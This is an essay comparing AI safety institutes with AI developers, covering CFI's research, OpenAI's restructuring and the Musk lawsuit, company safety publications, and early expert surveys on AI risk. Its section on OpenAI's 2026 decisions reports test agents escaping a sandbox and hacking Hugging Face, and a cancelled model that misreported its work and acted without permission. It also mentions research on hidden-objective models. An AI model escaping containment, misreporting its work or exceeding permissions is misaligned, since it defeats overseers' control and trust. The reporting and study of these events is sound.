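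Each answer is a matter of degree, and one does not determine the others. For example, an ordinary algorithm that treats some groups unfairly could entrench inequality for generations, which combines present capabilities with long-term effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected such cases because neither camp saw them as part of its work. They themselves worked mostly on the medium-term and long-term effects of AI systems not much more advanced than those that existed at the time.

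The labels had also led people to misunderstand each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could threaten humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Bostrom had never said it was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the real disagreement was about how important the risk was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. The AI researcher Andrew Ng denied that anyone could, comparing the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has set foot there.

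The last two rows of the table explain much of the hostility. The most extreme harms tend to be the least certain, so a researcher who insists on solid evidence and one who insists on the largest stakes will choose different problems, even if they agree on the facts. They may also disagree about morality. Someone who thinks we should help the worst-off people first will work on injustice regardless of the forecasts. Beliefs about the speed of AI progress matter too, since rapid progress would leave less time to prepare for advanced systems.

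*Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, an essay from the Trust & Technology Initiative, a Cambridge research network, proposed a research programme for the neglected period between the near and long term. It argued that purely near-term research tends to react to scandals, as when biased parole ratings and a mishandled transfer of hospital data to DeepMind made people take bias and privacy seriously, and that purely long-term research is too abstract to guide decisions today. It linked this problem to the Collingridge dilemma: people cannot predict a technology's effects while it is new, and by the time they can see the effects, it is often too late to change them. The essay proposed looking 5 to 15 years ahead, where researchers can still reason from current trends and the effects have not yet become entrenched.

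Judging by its references, the essay dates from about 2020. One of its examples was language models that could run fake online personas and corrupt public debate. This was a sensible topic to study two years before ChatGPT, and neither of the old labels fitted it. But five to fifteen years, though short for policy, is a long time in AI, and research of this kind needs constant revision if the capabilities arrive early.

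I think Prunkl and Whittlestone had the stronger argument about terminology, because saying which capabilities and effects a project concerns is clearer than calling it "long-term". But neither their scheme nor the bridging argument can settle how a centre should spend its money. Research that helps with both present and future harms may help less with future harms than research aimed at future harms would.

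### What CFI worked on

CFI's £10 million grant followed a year of alarm about machines that might escape human control. The main objection to the centre's breadth is that if it studies democracy, drones, gender and the meaning of personhood, it may have nobody left to work on that problem.

As a rough test, the table sorts 20 projects from Leverhulme CFI's *Completed Projects* and research programme descriptions. Small and large projects count equally, and a few could go in more than one row.

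| Subject | Projects | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Culture, history and justice | AI narratives; global AI narratives; history of AI; gender and AI; decolonising AI; drones | 6 |
| The safety and future course of AI | Value alignment; horizon-scanning; policy and responsible innovation; mid-term impacts; a role-playing exercise on AI strategy | 5 |
| Minds and how scientists study them | Kinds of intelligence; agents and persons; two projects on values in the science of intelligence | 4 |
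| Weapons, democracy and trust | Autonomous weapons; politics and democracy; trust and transparency | 3 |
| Technology that extends human abilities | Augmented intelligence; the ethics of augmentation | 2 |

A quarter of the projects were about where AI was heading and how to keep it safe. Only one, on value alignment, was directly about giving a machine the right goals, and CFI has finished it. The project on responsible innovation assumed that the industry had a good chance of developing a culture of "safety and benefits", and cited the signatures on FLI's 2015 letter as evidence.

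Work on the original problem continued in Cambridge. CFI and CSER jointly run a programme called AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), which Ó hÉigeartaigh has led. According to the Trust & Technology Initiative, the programme tries to identify developments in AI that could have extreme or long-lasting effects, recommend ways to reduce the risks, and get governments and companies to adopt them. In the role-playing exercise, which is one of its projects, participants act out how technology, governance and civil society interact as AI advances. AI:FAR's *Futures and foresight* lists a 2024 paper on what such games can teach about a race to build AI. This work deals with strategy and policy, not the technical problem of control.

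Some of the Leverhulme money also reached that problem through Russell's share at Berkeley. A grant that averaged £1 million a year across four universities could hardly have paid for a large technical laboratory as well as everything else. The objection is right about the proportions but wrong that nobody was left. Ó hÉigeartaigh had placed safety from very advanced AI at the core of the new centre, but it was handled by one programme in five.

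The shift has since gone further. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Our Research* describes CFI's purpose as ensuring that AI is "broadly beneficial" in the near, middle and long term. It lists subjects including transparency, consciousness, automated warfare, discrimination, democracy, geopolitics and the natural environment, but not superintelligence or loss of control. Rachel Adams, now CFI's executive director, also founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, which works on inclusive and equitable uses of AI. When she was appointed, she praised CFI's research on the "societal impacts and implications of AI", according to the institute's *Dr Rachel Adams*.

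### The end of the grant and the new institute

The Leverhulme Trust made CFI one of its first four research centres. In 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped to build longer-lasting funding on top of the grant. Ten years from CFI's opening is October 2026, and neither Cambridge nor the Trust appears to have announced a renewal. CFI still carries the Leverhulme name. The Trust has continued to fund AI research. In its 2025 competition it gave £10 million over ten years to a centre at Durham under Louise Amoore, as Durham University's *International research centre launches to explore impact of AI and algorithms* (2025) reported. Amoore said one question for the centre's research teams was how images and language are taking new forms in an age of AI, which is much closer to CFI's work on culture than to Bostrom's work.

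In November 2023 Cambridge placed CFI in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity with CSER and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA). The institute called itself an "umbrella structure" under which the centres would continue their own work. Its first director, Cave, justified it in the same way as the broad mission. He said in the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* that earlier waves of technology had made people richer and more numerous but had also done great harm, and that neither triumph nor calamity was inevitable.

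Unlike the other two, CHIA has researchers who build AI. One doctoral student was developing software that lets people with severe disabilities type by moving their eyes. Anna Korhonen, then its director, wanted language technology to reach at least a thousand more languages. For her, beneficial AI adapts to its users instead of making them adapt to it. A system could fully meet that standard and still be dangerous in Bostrom's sense, which is one reason to have CSER in the same building.

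In 2026 the institute is much larger than the Leverhulme grant alone could support. The University of Cambridge's *Institute Manager* (2026), a job advertisement from June, puts its spending at about £6 million a year and refers to "continued growth". Even if Cambridge had kept the whole Leverhulme grant, the money would have covered about a sixth of that spending. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* lists 53 people. The university also asks for private donations for the institute.

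Teaching has become a large part of its work. Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *Institute for Technology and Humanity, University of Cambridge* lists master's degrees in AI ethics, global risk and human-inspired AI, and a doctoral programme in human-inspired AI. The oldest course, in AI ethics and society, has attracted lawyers, journalists, health service staff and senior people from most of the major technology companies. Degrees need permanent teachers, and all three centres have recently hired some. Cambridge can now offer a few of the lasting careers that Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped for in 2015, though more are in the ethics of technology than in the control of superintelligence.

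Recent news from the Institute for Technology and Humanity has the same emphasis. The six items on its front page from April to July 2026 include a Digital Wellbeing Observatory, a project called AI for Social Good and the presence of CFI members at a European Union scientific panel. None of the headlines mentions extinction or superintelligence. CSER, however, still studies extinction and the collapse of civilisation. S. M. Amadae, a political scientist who became its director in March 2025, works on nuclear war, climate change and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. In May 2026 the University of Cambridge announced an open course on nuclear weapons that it had helped to launch. In November CHIA (2026) signed a three-year agreement with a policy centre at the California Institute of Technology. The agreement builds on a joint laboratory for climate and social intelligence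 and includes plans to exchange students.

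## The developers' case for making AI beneficial by building it

The institutes did not build the kind of AI that worried them, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do. These three AI developers (organisations that train and sell advanced AI models) disagree with the institutes mainly about method, and describe their purpose in almost the same words. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Google DeepMind wants "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", and Anthropic aims to develop advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), the wish to reduce large-scale risks from AI was an important motive for founding all three companies.

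### The argument for building

The developers assume that somebody will build very capable AI whatever any single company does. Whoever builds it decides what to train it to do, which requests it should refuse and who may use it. An institute can only advise on those decisions. In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI concluded that it had to build cutting-edge AI itself because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, calls its work "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming anyway, Anthropic thinks it better for companies that care about safety to lead its development.

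Building capable models also lets safety researchers study them. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it existed largely because "it's necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems", meaning the most capable ones. Some problems barely arise in weaker systems. For example, people can check a weak model's answers, but they cannot reliably rate answers they do not understand, so training on human ratings should work less well as models improve. Delaney and colleagues describe how researchers prepare for this by having one language model supervise a much more capable one, an experiment that requires a capable model.

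The history of training AI with human feedback supports the developers' case. Paul Christiano, who had received $50,000 in FLI's 2015 grant round, joined OpenAI, and in 2017 he and colleagues there and at DeepMind published a method in which people compare short clips of a system's behaviour and the system learns to do what they prefer. A simulated figure learned from about 900 comparisons to do a backflip, a movement for which it is hard to write down a reward. The method was intended as safety research, but it also makes chatbots more helpful, so it later became a standard step in training them, including ChatGPT. CHAI's researchers had a more careful theory of how a machine should learn what people want, but the companies had the models and used the simpler method.

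Finally, the developers argue that delay is harmful because the benefits of AI are so large. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes the company's responsibility as guiding the power of AI "toward broad, lasting benefit". A rough calculation shows how strong this argument could be. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or roughly 0.75%, die each year. If a superintelligence would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a very generous assumption for the developers, then a year's delay would be about as bad for people alive today as a 0.75% chance of extinction. The delay would be worth accepting only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

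How long to delay superintelligence depends heavily on whether future generations count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because so many people might live later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considered only people who are already alive and made a case for speed. He compared superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, where the patient should not wait for perfect safety. Even on this view, the right delay depends on how much safer an extra year would make superintelligence, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

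The weakest part of the developers' argument is its assumption that somebody will build advanced AI soon whether or not they do. OpenAI's founders were worried about Google's lead in AI, and Anthropic's founders about how OpenAI was handling safety, but each new company made it more likely that somebody would build advanced AI soon. Being in front also gives a company less freedom than the argument suggests, since it can make a safety decision that puts it at a disadvantage only if it can withstand falling behind.

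### OpenAI's path from non-profit to company

OpenAI began much closer to the institutes than to Google. On 11 December 2015, eleven months after Musk's gift to FLI, it announced itself as a non-profit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". FLI republished the announcement in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, where the founders say that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's site has "as possible" instead of "as is possible safely".

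*Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015) lists Musk, the investor Sam Altman, Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn and Peter Thiel of PayPal among the backers who pledged $1 billion to OpenAI. OpenAI planned to make any advances public and expected to spend only a "tiny fraction" of the money over the next few years, according to Fortune (2015).

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work". OpenAI promised in the charter that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It also expected to publish less of its research because of safety and security concerns.

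Musk left in 2018, according to Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. OpenAI says he had agreed in 2017 that it needed a for-profit company, but had wanted to control it. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in March 2019 because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit, whose board remained in charge. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and more than $10 billion later.

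The board dismissed Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The non-profit formally controlled the company, but in practice it could not remove the chief executive against the wishes of staff and investors.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. The change removed the limit on profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the directors but owns only about 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft.

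Musk had sued in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of "breach of charitable trust", which Michigan Public (2026) explains as abandoning the founding mission and profiting from the decision. According to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he wanted the court to remove Altman from the board and end the company's for-profit status. He also wanted damages, which The Decoder (2026) puts at $134 billion and Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) puts at $150 billion. If Musk had won, OpenAI would have had to give up its planned stock market listing and unwind its ties to Microsoft, Amazon and SoftBank, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains.

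The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal, and the appeal court does not appear to have ruled by December.

The law scholars Murray and Andhov (2026) point out in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had strayed from its mission. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations had come without conditions, and that the company had to restructure to compete in an expensive race with Google DeepMind. The second point follows from the argument for building. If OpenAI can do good only at the cutting edge, then whatever keeps it there serves the mission, including money from investors, which its founders had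 once been glad to do without. By that reasoning, hardly any way of raising money could count as a betrayal. By the time of the trial, the company was valued at $852 billion, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

### Institutes and developers compared

The table compares the institutes of 2012 to 2016 with the three developers. It simplifies both sides, because CFI worked on many subjects besides risk and the developers differ from one another.

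| | Institutes | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To understand AI that others build, and to reduce its risks | To build very capable AI and make it safe and useful |
| Measure of success | Research, trained researchers, influence on policy | Capable models, users, revenue, results on their own safety tests |
| Time horizon | Decades | Months to the next model, years to AGI |
| Research topics | Control of future machines, strategy, policy, ethics | Training, inspecting and testing present models |
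| Source of money | Foundations and a few rich donors | Investors and customers |
| What would make them stop | Losing their funding or their university host | A failed safety test, a government's demand, an agreement with rivals |

Much of the difference in daily work between developers and institutes comes from how they measure success. A developer learns within weeks whether people use a new model. An institute that tries to prevent a catastrophe cannot observe the ones it prevented, so its funders need other measures. In its forecast about CHAI, for example, Open Philanthropy used the centre's spending and its reputation with technical advisers.

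The institutes and the developers now also work on different timescales. In 2016 CFI had a ten-year grant and was planning for the coming decades. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, while preparing another model for October. At that pace, many generations of models would be released during a three-year study of a safety problem.

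Even before the developers had much to sell, they had far larger budgets than the institutes. In 2017 the main grants to CHAI, CFI and FHI, plus FLI's payments from its 2015 grant round, came to about $6.5 million. That figure leaves out CSER and some smaller donors, and some of FHI's grant was for later years. OpenAI, then a non-profit, spent $7.9 million that year on cloud computing alone, about a quarter of its expenses. DeepMind's total expenses were about $440 million, nearly 70 times the four institutes' total. With so little money, the institutes could not have trained leading models even if they had wanted to.

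### What the companies published about safety

Delaney and colleagues counted the safety research that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included work meant to make large-scale accidents or misuse less likely, and left out subjects such as bias and privacy. They found 80 papers and put each in the category that suited it best.

| Topic | What the research tries to do | Papers |
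|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even when the work is hard to judge | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out what a model represents from its internal numbers | 19 |
| Robustness | Prevent failures on unusual inputs and under attack | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 |
| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce attempts to gain power or resources | 3 |
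| Honesty | Make models report truthfully what they have learned | 3 |
| Safety by design | Find alternatives to deep learning that are safer from the start | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to design bioweapons | 2 |
| Model organisms | Build deliberately flawed models in order to study the flaws | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting with each other | 0 |
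| Control | Keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned | 0 |

The first four topics account for 69 of the 80 papers, and the research that the institutes began with is near the bottom. Delaney and colleagues use CHAI's assistance games as an example of work on power-seeking, and they include the mathematical theory of agents that MIRI had long promoted under safety by design. The two categories had five papers in total. The most neglected topics also include some of the problems Bostrom had described, such as a system that behaves well until it can safely stop. Control researchers address that possibility directly, because they assume that the model may already have bad intentions.

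Delaney and colleagues explain the pattern partly by three commercial incentives: a company's reputation, regulation, and whether the research makes its products more useful. Human feedback attracts research because it makes a chatbot both more helpful and less likely to insult its users. Safety by design attracts little because nobody has an alternative to deep learning that works as well. Research on model organisms could even harm a company, since the results might alarm the public or encourage new regulation, and a court might be more likely to find the company negligent if its own research had revealed the danger. Companies have good reasons to design evaluations, but also a reason to make them easy to pass.

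The count is weak evidence of how much the companies cared about safety overall, because it does not compare these papers with the companies' other research and it misses unpublished work. Companies may keep robustness research secret because it could help attackers. The zero for multi-agent safety also understates DeepMind's work, since DeepMind had published relevant papers that the search missed because of their titles or first authors. Commercial incentives do not explain everything, since Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers although few customers would notice the results.

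These figures are now out of date, and one of the accompanying forecasts has held up poorly. Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to remain unattractive to companies, though they thought Anthropic might continue its work on model organisms. Anthropic has since expanded that work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), its researchers trained a model to pursue a secret aim and challenged four teams to discover it, and three succeeded.

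A later and broader study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Strauss, Moure and colleagues, examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. It classed 1,178 of them, about one in eight, as concerned with safety or reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, and paid less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. The study's definitions differ too much from those used for the earlier 80 papers to allow a direct comparison, but both studies found companies working mostly on the model itself and much less on what happens around it.

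### What has made a developer stop

OpenAI's decisions in the summer and autumn of 2026 are much better evidence than papers. In June the American government asked the company to stagger the release of its model GPT-5.6 and have each customer's access approved, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. Then AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Seetharaman reported in a wire story of 1 September that OpenAI had responded by pausing much of its model development for two weeks.

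OpenAI also moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. These pauses delayed research inside the company, not just a product launch, so they are among the best evidence that a developer will accept a real setback for safety.

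A second problem concerned GPT-6 Astra, which had played no part in the break-out. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presented this finding and the Hugging Face incident as signs of growing risk. OpenAI added more safety tests and released the model on 3 September. By then it had decided that GPT-6 Astra did reach the critical level, the first of its models to do so. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

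On 28 September OpenAI went further and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*), which it had planned to release in October. It was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that it was less honest about what it had and had not done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was not reliable enough to release.

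The cancellation supports the developers' claim about research, because only people with access to the finished model could have discovered these faults. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would put safety before profit. Customers do not want an assistant that lies about its work, so the faults would also have made the model harder to sell. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. GPT-6 Astra was the harder test, because customers wanted the abilities that made it dangerous. In that case, OpenAI chose a short delay and restricted access.

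On the day of the cancellation, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper proposed that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any major reinforcement learning run, but called full "safety cases", like those in aviation or nuclear power, an "aspirational north star". By 18 November, OpenAI had described, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, separate checks for research, internal use and public release. The company chooses these checks and decides whether its models pass them.

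Earlier promises held up less well under competition. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new "Superalignment" team, which would study how to control systems smarter than people. Within a year both of the team's leaders had left and OpenAI had disbanded it. One of them, Jan Leike, moved to Anthropic after writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In April 2025 OpenAI revised its rules on dangerous capabilities to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

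Anthropic made a similar change. In 2023 it had promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. It dropped the unilateral promise in February 2026, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors continued. He may well be right, but that removes much of the advantage of having a cautious company in the lead. If such a company can slow down only when its rivals do, the least cautious of the serious competitors has a large influence on how fast they all move.

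The developers now acknowledge this. OpenAI has said it will argue for international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Altman has discussed a joint pause with rival companies, though Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) noted that agreement might be difficult. By 1 December Altman and Brockman had proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, which developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. According to AI Today's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), they argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. They wanted the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but did not specify where the threshold should be or how a company would pass.

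## The objection that the warnings came too early and from the wrong people

In 2015 many leading AI researchers thought it much too early to worry about AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. Some critics added that the people raising the alarm knew little about AI.

### The case for waiting

Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu when a journalist asked him about the warnings in early 2015. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said a crowded, polluted Mars might be a terrible problem in a few hundred years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He was still using the comparison in March 2016, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says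 Robots Will Take Your Job*.

In making the comparison, Ng granted that dangerous AI was possible, but he argued that researchers could do nothing useful about it yet. He saw no "realistic path" to it from the software of 2015, and thought human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". His evidence was machine translation. Programs that translated between English and Chinese had been trained on nearly all the parallel texts in existence, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of them. If human-level AI depended on an undiscovered way of learning, researchers could not yet study how to control it.

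Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, objected instead in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) that the popular fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". A program can be very good at a task without acting on its own initiative. He also had evidence of AI's limits from a contest in which his institute offered $50,000 for a program that could pass the multiple-choice part of a New York science exam for eighth-graders (about age 13). According to Inverse, 8,000 teams competed and none scored above 60%. In Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, Etzioni called deep learning unbeatable where training examples were plentiful, as they were for AlphaGo, which had learned from 30 million positions. But he thought intelligence involved much more than that.

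Even researchers who took superintelligence seriously disagreed about how to build it. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked experts which approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs. Respondents could choose more than one. Cognitive science was the most common choice at 48%, while 40% chose artificial neural networks and 33% chose methods that were still completely unknown. A researcher who designed safeguards for one of these approaches would probably have picked the wrong one.

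Premature alarm could also do harm. LeCun had written in 2013 that hype "killed AI four times in the last five decades", as quoted in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. In each case, funders had expected too much and then cut research budgets. Frightening predictions added the risk that governments would restrict useful research, such as work on safer cars or preventing medical errors, because of a machine that did not exist. Legislators would have had to guess what the dangerous machine would look like, and a law based on a bad guess could have been hard to undo.

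### Etzioni's survey and the reply

Etzioni thought that Bostrom had misrepresented expert opinion, so he ran his own survey. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for long and significant contributions to the field. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never".

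Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable future. By that standard, 92.5% of the fellows did not foresee superintelligence, and he concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Russell answered Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Bostrom had written that "it is no part of the argument" of his book that a breakthrough was near. Etzioni also had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had taken part in the survey and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted one of the best-known people worried about AI as unworried. Dafoe and Russell suggested that an equally good headline would have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. That is a little too strong,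 since experts can expect superintelligence without thinking it inevitable, but they were right that the answers did not support Etzioni's conclusion.

Etzioni replied that scientists should judge the risk by data and that "time will tell" who was right about the details. He also apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

Dafoe and Russell refuted Etzioni but not Ng. If superintelligence is 40 years away and learning to control it will take 40 years, researchers should start now. But this assumes that the early years of research would produce something. Dafoe and Russell compared people who study the risks of AI to nuclear engineers who study meltdowns. Those engineers have a reactor design to analyse, though, and Ng's complaint was that AI researchers had nothing comparable. Their other example was the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the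 nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours after Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". This shows how quickly a path can appear after experts have denied that it exists, but not that anyone could have designed a safe reactor before Szilard's idea.

### What the other surveys found

Dafoe and Russell relied on Müller and Bostrom's survey, which had asked about harm as well as dates. The experts belonged to four groups.

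| Group | Replies | Median year by which a machine has a 50% chance of doing most jobs as well as a typical person | Average probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome | Average probability of existential catastrophe alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 35% | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 36% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 19% | 6% |
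| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 21% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 31% | 18% |

The survey's overall figures overstate the concern among technical researchers. About two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and they gave much higher probabilities of catastrophe than the other respondents. Dafoe and Russell wrote that more than half of the most-cited respondents saw at least a 15% chance of a bad outcome. They did not mention that only 29 people in this group had replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15.

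Sceptics may also have refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To check for this bias, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, but only three answered. Those three did not expect human-level machines any later than the earlier respondents did, though so few answers are weak evidence.

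The two surveys are consistent on timing. The most-cited authors gave human-level machines an even chance of arriving by 2050 and thought superintelligence might well take decades more. People with those views would choose "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey. Neither survey shows that most researchers dismissed the danger or that most expected it soon.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compared researchers' forecasts from later, larger surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, the last of 2,778 people. The surveys asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The forecasts gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the first survey, 2060 in the second and 2047 in the third. The last two surveys were a little over a year apart, and ChatGPT was released between them.

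The answers also depended heavily on the wording. Researchers asked for the year when human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The 2023 forecast was 2047 when the question was about all tasks and 2116 when it was about all occupations, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Forecasts this unstable could not support Etzioni's confident conclusion or an equally confident opposite one. Muehlhauser had already advised readers of the World Economic Forum in 2014 to distrust confident claims that such machines were either near or far off.

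Grace and colleagues also asked about Russell's argument that a very advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. That is close to Ng's position, but 70% of respondents also wanted society to give safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016.

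### The "expanding experts"

The warnings also drew criticism because of who gave them. Marginal Revolution observed in May 2015 that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers. The sociologist Vassilis Galanos took up this complaint in *Exploring expanding expertise* (2018), a study of what he called "expanding experts", people with undoubted expertise in one field who speak with authority about another. A physicist's fame, for example, gives weight to his opinion of AI even if he has never worked on it.

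Galanos used press statements and government policy documents to compile a chronology from 2014, when the first warnings appeared, to 2018. He traced how prestigious scientists and entrepreneurs built on one another's warnings in the press, and how these warnings influenced policy documents of the European Union, Britain and the United States. He found that AI experts were largely absent from these debates and recommended including them in policymaking. He also called for research into the networks connecting the famous commentators with the new institutes.

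His later doctoral thesis complicates the finding about policy. For *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023), he interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly between 2017 and 2019. He again concluded that public figures without technical training had shaped public opinion and policy, but he also wrote that governments had come to treat AI as a narrow technical field, with little connection to the old ambition of replicating intelligence. If so, the warnings influenced officials' writing more than their decisions. The interviews also show that specialists contributed to the hype alongside famous outsiders. Specialists feared that hype would make people expect or dread more than the field could deliver, yet many admitted to exaggerating a little themselves to win funding.

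Galanos's description fits the newspapers better than the institutes. Russell, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, helped write the first warning. Bengio, Hinton and LeCun signed FLI's open letter of January 2015, as did DeepMind's founders, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. In May 2015 Slate Star Codex listed ten living AI researchers who had spoken of extreme risks or a coming intelligence explosion. One was Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning and had said that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries".

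The signatures and the list refute the claim that nobody who understood AI was concerned, but they don't show that AI researchers in general shared Hawking's fears. The letter was worded so mildly that signing it didn't commit anyone to those fears, and LeCun signed it while publicly playing down the danger. The list was hand-picked and included people who weren't afraid, such as Hans Moravec, who welcomed the prospect of robots as humanity's heirs.

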